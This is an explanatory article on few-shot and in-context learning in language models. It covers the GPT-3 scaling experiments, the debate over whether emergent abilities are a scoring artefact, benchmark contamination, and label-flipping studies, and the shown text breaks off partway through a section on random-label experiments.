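# Few-shot learning in large language models: how learning from the prompt changes with model size and context length

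## What it means for a language model to learn from its prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats, which lets it produce answers, translations or program code. The text a user supplies is the prompt. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model will often do that task on a new case, even where it fails without the examples. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It is one form of in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using material in the prompt, without any change to the model itself.

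The ability to learn from a prompt came to wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on dozens of tasks without training it separately on any of them. They reported that examples in the prompt generally helped larger models more than smaller ones.

### Tokens, weights and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual string is split into several. In GPT-3 a token corresponds to about 0.7 English words on average, so 2,048 tokens hold roughly 1,400 words. The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed in advance. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

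A language model consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the number of parameters is the model's size. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Developers set the weights through pretraining. The model predicts the next token at every point in an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens during pretraining. For today's leading models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

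Pretraining reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 nats if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.61 nats if it gave it one in a hundred. Guessing blindly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. Small differences in the average loss matter, since a fall of 0.1 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.1 times as much probability as before.

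Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text and isn't trained to be helpful. For example, when GPT-3 was given the opening sentence of a news article, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and wrote replies to it. When Brown and colleagues put three earlier news articles in the prompt, the model reliably wrote short articles instead.

The older solution is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, usually on examples of one task. At the time of GPT-3, this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Developers also fine-tune models to follow instructions of any kind, which produces instruction-tuned models. Base models, which have not had this training, still respond to instructions to some degree, as *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024)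 points out, so the boundary between the two is not sharp. The distinction nevertheless affects how to read the evidence. GPT-3's results in 2020 came from base models, whereas an instruction-tuned model may do well without examples because its developers have already trained it on similar requests.

### Attention and the context window

If a model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, it needs another way to carry information from an example at the top to an answer at the bottom. Most current models use attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, a network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

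In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers at every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position, and each comparison yields a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the current position takes in the values mixed in those proportions. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a proportion of zero, so each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Otherwise the model could look up the token it is supposed to predict.

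The weights that produce queries, keys and values are the same for every prompt, but the proportions in which attention combines the values from earlier tokens depend on the text. A demonstration (one worked example of the task, with its input and answer) can therefore change what the model computes two thousand tokens later without changing any weights. In GPT-3, some layers attend only to nearby tokens, and these alternate with layers that attend to all earlier tokens.

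A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output as well as the prompt. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, and several current models have windows of a million. The guide also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. A model's effective context length, the length up to which it still makes use of its input, is often shorter than the advertised window.

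### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

The number of demonstrations in a prompt is its shot count. A zero-shot prompt has none and relies on an instruction or a question. A one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has from a handful to about a hundred. Researchers call a prompt with hundreds or more demonstrations many-shot.

One of the tests that Brown and colleagues devised for GPT-3 shows how this works in practice. They took common English words and inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and the model had to recover the original word. A prompt with three demonstrations could look like this:

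```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l = reciprocal
m/o.u!n t.a/i n = mountain
w!i n/d.o w =
```

The right continuation is "window". The instruction helps little and is slightly misleading, because the letters are already in the correct order. Brown and colleagues used the same instruction for four other puzzles, including anagrams and words spelled backwards. The demonstrations distinguish this puzzle from the others by showing that the answer is what remains after removing the symbols and spaces. They also show the format, which is one word after the equals sign with no comment. The largest model rarely solved such cases with the instruction alone, but solved about two thirds of them with 100 demonstrations.

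The task is harder than it looks because the model receives the distorted word as a string of single letters and symbols, while the answer is typically one or two tokens that each stand for a chunk of a word. To produce the answer, the model must have learned during training how its tokens are spelled.

### Two loops of learning

Brown and colleagues describe learning from a prompt as part of a process with two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which slowly changes the model's weights and builds a broad stock of skills and pattern recognition. The inner loop runs while the model reads a single text. It quickly adapts those skills to the task at hand, changing only the temporary numbers the model computes as it reads. They use "in-context learning" only for the inner loop and call the whole arrangement meta-learning, or learning how to learn. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still presents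 the subject in these terms.

GPT-3's outer loop used 300 billion training tokens, enough to fill its context window almost 150 million times, while its inner loop has only one window. Learning in the inner loop is also temporary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) contrasts it with continual learning, in which a model keeps what it acquires. Learning from the prompt cannot overwrite older skills the way further training sometimes does, but its effects last only as long as the examples stay in the window.

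Training on next-token prediction creates an inner loop partly because the training text is full of small tasks that nobody put there as lessons. For example, Radford and colleagues found passages in GPT-2's training data in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. Someone who reads a bilingual word list will notice after a few lines that each line pairs a word with its translation, and will predict the rest more easily. A model that does the same has a lower loss, so pretraining favours weights that make this possible.

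Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that training a model to predict the next token leads it to learn from context. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at each position, and each of these depends on all the preceding tokens. If a model has perfectly matched the statistics of its training text, the loss at each position equals the uncertainty that remains after reading the preceding tokens. If those statistics do not change with position, more context can lower this uncertainty but cannot raise it.

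Experiments with transformers trained on small artificial languages tested the argument. With a biased coin, earlier tosses carry no information about later ones, and the loss stayed flat as the context grew. In a sequence of zeros and ones where two ones never occur in a row, only the immediately preceding token helped. With a mixture of sources, such as one that produces sentences about Harry Potter and another about Willy Wonka, the early tokens reveal which source is producing the text, which makes later tokens easier to predict. In these experiments, the measured loss approached the predicted curves as training went on.

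This explains why any model that predicts well should show some in-context learning. However, the argument applies only to texts like those in training, and it does not explain how a model handles a rule that is new to it. That gap matters because demonstrations can help in two ways. In task recognition, the model uses them to identify a task it learned in training. In task learning, it uses them to work out a new rule for getting from input to answer. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that cover both. They thought GPT-3 probably learned the word puzzles from scratch from the prompt, while its ability to translate must have come from pretraining.

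Researchers still disagreed about this five years later, and *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes the research as confused by contradictory claims. Part of the disagreement is over what "in-context learning" means. Some researchers use the term only for copying patterns from the prompt, while Lampinen and colleagues use it for any case where earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions. By their definition, working out what a pronoun refers to is a simple case of in-context learning, and learning from demonstrations is a fairly narrow one.

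### How many demonstrations fit in a window

The inner loop can use only what fits in the context window, so the number of demonstrations it can use depends on their length in tokens. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which never joins a letter to a punctuation mark but can join a space to the letter that follows. The distorted form of "succession" therefore takes 17 tokens, ten for the letters and seven for the punctuation marks. The full demonstration, with the equals sign, the answer and a line break, takes about 20. A short paragraph with a question and an answer may need 200.

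| Context window | Demonstrations of 20 tokens | Demonstrations of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens (GPT-2) | about 50 | about 5 |
| 2,048 tokens (GPT-3) | about 100 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 50,000 | 5,000 |

These are upper limits, since the instruction, the new case and the answer also need room. They are consistent with the GPT-3 experiments by Brown and colleagues, which typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations. The word puzzles used 100, which at 20 tokens each would leave 48 tokens for everything else.

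The million-token window in the bottom row holds between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, which would have been a respectable fine-tuning dataset in 2020. If the model can make use of that many examples, a user can put into a prompt what previously required a training run.

### GPT-2 as forerunner

Prompting with demonstrations is older than GPT-3; Radford and colleagues did it with GPT-2 in 2019. For translation, they gave the model pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by an English sentence and another equals sign. For Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, they started the prompt with example questions and answers so that the model would pick up the short answer style.

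GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly, while systems that could search for relevant documents scored between 30% and 50%. The test was not easy. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right. Still, the results were an early sign that accuracy improves with model size. The smallest of the four models in the study, with 117 million parameters, scored no higher than the 1% achieved by a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of question.

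Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" to mean that the weights had not changed, even when the prompt contained examples. Brown and colleagues considered this ambiguous and instead labeled prompts by the number of demonstrations. A "zero-shot" score from 2019 and one from 2020 may therefore come from quite different prompts.

### Model size and prompt length

Brown and colleagues had reason to expect larger models to learn better from their prompts. If in-context learning draws on skills stored in the weights, a model with more weights should have more skills to draw on. Experiments on in-context learning vary model size and prompt length, which is often expressed as the number of demonstrations.

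A language model's loss falls with both model size and the amount of preceding text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a given model's loss fell steadily from the beginning of the context window to the end. Larger models improved faster over the early tokens and reached a lower loss at token 1,024. Model size and context are not interchangeable, though. On the very first tokens of a text, fairly small models trained with a window of only eight tokens could beat the largest models trained with a window of 1,024.

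Test scores are harder to interpret than loss. Let A(N, K) be the accuracy of a model with N parameters after K demonstrations. The gain from the demonstrations is A(N, K) − A(N, 0). A larger model may score higher because it learned more in training, which raises both terms and can leave the difference unchanged. A longer prompt may help because the additional examples make the rule clearer, or because the text happens to contain facts that the answer requires. Any of these could raise the score, so it is still unclear whether greater size and longer prompts strengthen the same ability or two different ones.

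## The GPT-3 experiments on eight model sizes

To find out whether in-context learning improves with size, Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the same kind of model, ranging from 125 million parameters to the full-size GPT-3. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens and have a 2,048-token context window.

The eight GPT-3 models have 0.125, 0.35, 0.76, 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Up to 13 billion, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times as large as the one before it, but the largest model is more than 13 times as large as the second largest. Several of the study's most striking results, including the disputed ones, appear between these two models.

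### How the tests worked

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set and placed them in the prompt before the question. The number of demonstrations depended on how many fitted in the context window. They used only 5 for QuAC, a reading test in which each demonstration includes a long passage, and 100 for the word puzzles. They repeated the tests with one demonstration and with none.

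"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" scored answers differently depending on the type of question. For multiple choice, it calculated the probability the model gave each option as a continuation of the prompt and counted the most probable option as the answer. It usually averaged this probability per token so that long options were not at a disadvantage. For open questions, the model wrote an answer, and a program compared it with the reference answer. In arithmetic and the word puzzles, one wrong character made the whole answer wrong.

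### What demonstrations added to the largest model

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on six of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
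| Winogrande | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Random insertion | Remove stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

The first two rows, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, both test facts that the model must have stored in its weights, since it could not look anything up. Yet 64 demonstrations added 7 points on TriviaQA and 27 on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. The demonstrations cannot have taught the model many of the facts it needed, because they covered other questions. Much of the gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give, so that it could put facts it had already stored into the expected form.

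Format matters even more on LAMBADA. The answer is always the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the plain passage indicates that the sentence must end there, so a model gives some probability to words that would continue it. The few-shot prompts therefore used a fill-in-the-blank layout. One demonstration describes someone buying "a ball, a glove, and a", followed by a blank, an arrow and the missing word. With 15 demonstrations in this layout, GPT-3 scored 10 points higher than it did zero-shot on the plain passage, but with only one it scored almost 4 points lower. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% with no demonstrations to 22.0% with 15. Demonstrations can therefore reduce accuracy when a model does not pick up their pattern.

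Random insertion, a puzzle that requires no factual knowledge, has the largest gain in the table. GPT-3 scored higher on it after one demonstration (45.4%) than the 13-billion-parameter model did after a hundred (27.3%). On ARC Challenge, by contrast, 50 demonstrations made practically no difference.

### Thirty-two examples against a training set

Brown and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models, mainly on SuperGLUE, a set of eight reading and reasoning tasks. With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to beat BERT-Large's overall score. The best fine-tuned system reached 89.0.

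This saves many labelled examples but not computation, since GPT-3 has almost 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large. The average hides large differences between tasks. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0% and BERT-Large 70.6%. On four of the eight tasks, GPT-3 did not beat BERT-Large.

GPT-3's worst result was on WiC (Word in Context), which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One pair contrasts an outfitter who equips a safari with an outfitter who sells boots. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, while random guessing would score 50%. Rewording the prompt in several ways did not help.

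GPT-3 was also weak on ANLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ANLI's designers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. In the third and hardest round, all seven smaller models scored about 33%, which is what random guessing among three answers would give. GPT-3 reached 40.2% with 50 demonstrations, against 48.3% for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 scored 36.8% in the first round and 34.0% in the second.

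WiC and ANLI both require the model to compare two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have done poorly on them because it reads in one direction only and cannot go back over the first sentence after reading the second. They proposed building a large model that reads in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, scored clearly above chance on WiC at 540 billion parameters. Reading in both directions was therefore not necessary for WiC, and GPT-3's failure at one size was a poor guide to what one-directional models could do.

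No model in the series could spell words backwards. Even with 100 demonstrations, GPT-3 solved only 0.44% of the cases, and the test included palindromes such as "kayak", which a model can solve by copying the word.

### Does the benefit of demonstrations grow with size?

Two graphs support the study's best-known claim, that larger models learn better from their prompts. The first plots each model's accuracy on random insertion against the number of demonstrations, and the curves rise more steeply for larger models. The second plots average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size for zero-, one- and few-shot prompts. All three lines rise, but the few-shot line rises faster than the zero-shot line.

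In the caption of the second graph, Brown and colleagues wrote that this result demonstrates that larger models are more proficient at in-context learning. They were more cautious in the main text, where they wrote that the gap often grows with model size, "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are more proficient, and warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

The detailed scores in the study's appendix support the weaker wording. The next table shows the few-shot gain, A(N, K) − A(N, 0), in percentage points for six of the eight sizes.

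| Parameters | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | LAMBADA | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | +3 | +4 | −21 | +1 |
| 350 million | +9 | +9 | −14 | +3 |
| 1.3 billion | +12 | +15 | −7 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +13 | +20 | +9 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +16 | +25 | +9 | +40 |
| 175 billion | +7 | +27 | +10 | +23 |

Only WebQuestions fits the claim well over the whole range of model sizes. On LAMBADA, the gain turns from negative to positive between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and then hardly changes. On TriviaQA, the gain grows up to 13 billion parameters and then falls by more than half.

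A high zero-shot score leaves less room for improvement, which explains some of these reversals. In two-digit addition, GPT-3 got 76.9% right without demonstrations and 100% with them, so it could not have gained more than 23.1 points. Measuring the gain as the share of errors that demonstrations removed avoids this problem. The gain in two-digit addition then grows with model size after all, from 47% at 13 billion parameters to 100% at 175 billion. On TriviaQA it still shrinks, from 27% to 19%. Whether larger models benefit more from demonstrations depends on the task and on how the gain is measured.

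The averages also include gains that have little to do with learning a task. On WiC, for example, the seven smaller models scored 0% with zero-shot prompts, although random guessing would score 50%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the form of the answers rather than the meanings of words. Demonstrations that only raise such a model to chance would still add about six points to its average over the eight SuperGLUE tasks.

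### The jump in arithmetic

Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic scores jumped between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3. With 50 demonstrations, the smaller model solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of each harder type of problem. GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions, 94% of three-digit subtractions and about a quarter of the four-digit problems. The score on two-digit multiplication rose from 7% to 29%.

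GPT-3 was not simply recalling arithmetic problems it had seen. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's mistakes were also typical of calculation, such as failing to carry a one.

The jump between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters mainly reflects a better ability to add, rather than a better ability to learn from demonstrations. Accuracy also jumped when the models were given no demonstrations, rising from 15.4% to 76.9% on two-digit addition. Across the arithmetic tests, GPT-3 without demonstrations did better than the smaller models with them.

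Wei and colleagues surveyed such jumps. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. The score stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs well above it. In their list, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion, and WiC at 540 billion.

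The idea that abilities can appear without warning in larger models drew attention partly because of its implications for safety. If it is true, developers who test a small model learn little about what the next one will be able to do, and a dangerous ability could appear the same way addition did.

### Scoring whole answers or single digits

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the models improve gradually and that the scoring method creates the jump. An exact-match score gives a point only if the entire answer is right, so the chance of earning the point is the product of the chances of getting each part right.

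If a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁴. The average number of wrong digits is 4 × (1 − p).

| Accuracy per digit | Loss per digit | Fully correct answers | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 nats | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 nats | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 81% | 0.2 |

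When a model's accuracy per digit rises from 0.50 to 0.80, it makes fewer than half as many digit errors, but its exact-match score rises more than sixfold. The effect is stronger for longer answers. On a ten-digit answer, the same three models would score 0.1%, 11% and 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues relate the exact-match score to model size through the loss. If the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows, then p, the probability of the correct token, rises smoothly too, because it equals e to the power of minus the loss. For an answer of L tokens, the exact-match score is roughly p to the power of L. Plotted against model size, this score stays close to zero for a long stretch and then rises sharply, even though the model has not changed abruptly.

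The size of the test adds to the illusion. A model with a per-digit accuracy of 0.2 does better than guessing digits at random, but it would get only about 3 of 2,000 four-digit answers fully right. A slightly worse model, or the same model on a smaller test, would probably score zero and seem to have no ability at all.

The researchers tested the argument on four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two demonstrations and had it multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and scores improved steadily with size.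 With more test problems, every model did better than chance even under exact match.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked beyond arithmetic, at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified there appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit or none. Replacing the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, also removed the sudden jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models. Another experiment deliberately produced jumps in small image-recognition networks. The networks improved smoothly, but they seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they had to classify several images in a row correctly to earn a point.

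### How much the scoring argument explains

The argument accounts for the shape of the arithmetic curves, but the simple formula does not fit GPT-3's scores closely. An accuracy of 80% on three-digit addition implies about 93% accuracy per digit. At that rate GPT-3 should have solved around 75% of the four-digit additions, but it solved about 25%. Its accuracy per digit was lower on longer sums, perhaps because they need more carrying. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent and use the formula only as an approximation.

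A more serious weakness is that their set of models did not include the version with 13 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest. A line through four points can look smooth whatever happens in that gap. Their results show that partial credit removes the appearance of a jump between the sizes they had, but do not establish whether the ability to add improves evenly from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters.

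Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and agreed that exact match can make small improvements look like a sudden one. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even at model sizes where accuracy had not changed. But they called the explanation incomplete at best, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a series of digits that must all be correct.

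Schaeffer and colleagues answered that point with the Brier score, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes their answer. A good score for multiple choice should reflect how well a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and the Brier score can improve when that ability doesn't. On four-option questions where each option is right equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75, half as high, though neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore mean that models are becoming less overconfident, while the ability to answer still appears later and more abruptly.

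The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and the conversion of phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling among the tasks whose scores still rose sharply when answers received partial credit. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the rescoring had fully ruled out emergence.

Part of the disagreement comes from overstatement. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that the mirage exists "only" because of the choice of metric. The paper argues only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

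To forecast what the next model will do, it helps to track loss or partial credit and to use large tests, since these reveal progress before exact-match scores move. Exact match is often the right measure for people who want to use the model, because a bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong. A rise from 6% to 81% correct answers turns a useless tool into a fairly useful one, even if accuracy on each digit improved gradually. Similarly, when a dangerous ability requires many steps to go right in a row, gradual progress on each step can still produce a sudden change in what a model can complete.

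### Is there a threshold near 100 billion parameters?

A stronger claim, still made in 2026, is that in-context learning appears only in models with around 100 billion parameters. A few of the GPT-3 results seem to support it. On a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, 20 demonstrations changed the seven smaller models' scores by between −5 and +3 points but raised GPT-3's by 11.5. Similarly, only the largest model made progress on ANLI.

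Other results in the same study show that the claim does not hold in general. In translation from Romanian to English, the model with 350 million parameters scored 2.7 BLEU with only an instruction, 15.4 with one demonstration and 20.7 with 64. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The score with 64 demonstrations is slightly higher than the score GPT-3, which is 500 times larger, achieved with none. The small model also gained 9 points on WebQuestions with demonstrations.

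In these cases, the demonstrations may only have told the small model which of its existing skills to use. The word puzzles are harder to explain this way. In one of them, the model must recover a word whose letters have been shifted around in a circle, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". The 350-million-parameter model solved 0.7% of these without demonstrations and 9.3% with 100. The result is poor, but it is a clear improvement on a task that the training text is unlikely to have contained. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had also responded to examples in its prompt. Later measurements of loss also suggest that small models use their context, since small and large models improve by about the same amount between the early and late tokens of a text.

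The figure of roughly 100 billion parameters may come from research on other methods. Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations show the intermediate steps of a solution, began to beat ordinary few-shot prompting at about that size. Early work on fine-tuning models to follow instructions found a benefit at a similar size, but neither result is a threshold for in-context learning itself.

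Even where an ability appears only above a certain model size, that size can change. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA performed near chance but a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better. They suggest that better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens may explain the difference. Instruction-following at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but it soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. The sizes at which abilities first appeared in 2020 or 2022 therefore reflect the training methods of the time as much as the abilities themselves.

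### What the design leaves open

Each model size was trained only once, so the study has no measure of how much two runs of the same size can differ by chance. Some of the scores suggest that the differences are not negligible. In zero-shot translation from Romanian, the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 16.3, 8.3 and 20.2. The underlying ability to translate is unlikely to halve and then more than double as models grow. This kind of noise does not undermine the broad trends over eight sizes and dozens of tasks, but it can make a conclusion about one task unreliable when that conclusion depends on one model, as every claim about a jump at 175 billion parameters does.

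The eight models also differed in training computation and depth. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest used about 1,400 times as much computation as the smallest. It has 96 layers, compared with 12 in the smallest. The experiments cannot separate the effect of more parameters from that of more computation. Later models suggest that this distinction matters. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's Gopher but used a similar amount of computation. Wei and colleagues show that both scored well above chance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while models of around 10 billion parameters scored at about chance level.

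Where a task had a separate development set of labelled examples for trying things out, Brown and colleagues tested several shot counts on it and used the best one for the final test. This gave the few-shot scores an advantage over the zero-shot scores. A user with only 20 examples cannot tune the shot count this way, so the results are somewhat better than a prompt with 20 examples would give in practice. The appendix also lists one shot count per task for all eight models, and the count that suited the largest model did not always suit the others. In two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with one demonstration but only 55.5% with 50. Its gain over the zero-shot score is 58 points with one demonstration and 40 with 50, so the choice of shot count also changes how it compares with GPT-3.

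### Test questions in the training text

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Brown and colleagues tried to remove all overlaps with their benchmarks before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how much overlap between the benchmarks and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. It flagged every benchmark question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 13 in a row and fewer for short questions, and compared the model's score on the unflagged questions with its score on the full set. A clearly lower score on the unflagged questions would have suggested that memorization had inflated the result. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their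 questions flagged, but in most cases the score hardly changed.

Many of the flags were harmless. In the reading tests, the training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers. Two results remained doubtful, and Brown and colleagues marked both with an asterisk. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 29% of the questions were flagged, and the score fell by 3 points when they were removed. In the original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, 132 of the 273 items were in the training text in some form, and the score fell by 2.6 points without the flagged items.

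The contamination check misses questions that the training text contains in other words, and the unflagged questions may be easier or harder than the rest. In PIQA, a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop despite having much less capacity to memorise, which suggests that the flagged questions were easier. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so contamination could look like an improvement in ability as models grow. But Brown and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between small and large models in how much the scores changed, so contamination is unlikely to have produced the overall trend.

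### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation of their work that it is uncertain whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one it learned in training. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model has seen the same task in another format, or has to adapt a general skill, such as answering questions, to a particular style. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. Different tasks probably fall at different points, and they add that it is not clear which skills humans learn from scratch either.

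"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes an informal test that comes close to learning a task entirely from the prompt. GPT-3 was given definitions of invented words and asked to use each in a sentence. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about one that an uncle had given as a gift. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it formed the past tense "screeghed" and used it in a slightly odd sentence. The meanings can only have come from the prompt, but GPT-3 may well have learned how to use a newly defined word during training, since dictionaries and textbooks are full of definitions followed by examples.

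Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model has recognised a familiar task or learned a new one, because both can produce the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the prompt so that the answers would differ, for instance by giving the demonstrations wrong labels.

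## Experiments with altered labels: learning a task or recognising it

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and a language model then labels a new review correctly. The model may have learned from these examples which label goes with which kind of review. Or it may have recognised the task as sentiment analysis, which it had already learned in training, without using the labels on individual reviews. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by changing the labels in the prompt.

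*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the difference precisely. In pure task recognition, the model's answer depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change it. In task learning, the pairs matter because the new mapping from input to label can only come from them. With an ordinary prompt whose labels are correct, a model can do both at once.

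### One prompt with four sets of labels

Each column of the table below is one prompt. All four contain the same demonstrations and end with the same new review, "A joy from start to finish", which the model has to label.

| | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The acting was superb" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "I left after ten minutes" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
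| "A warm and funny film" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "The plot makes no sense" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| Answer from prior knowledge | positive | positive | positive | none |
| Answer from the demonstrations | positive | none | negative | foo |

Random labels follow no rule, so a model can do well only by relying on prior knowledge. Flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts that knowledge. With meaningless labels, the model may be able to recognise the new review as favourable, but it needs the demonstrations to learn that favourable reviews are labelled "foo".

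In tests with flipped labels, researchers usually still count the true label as correct. A model that scores 90% with true labels and follows the flipped ones perfectly would score 10%. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be guessing, or it may be following the flipped labels about half the time and what it learned in training the other half.

### Random labels cost little

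Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared true and random labels in demonstrations from 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The six models they tested ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. They scored every model in two ways. The direct method picks the label most probable after the input, while the channel method puts the label first and picks the one that makes the input most probable.

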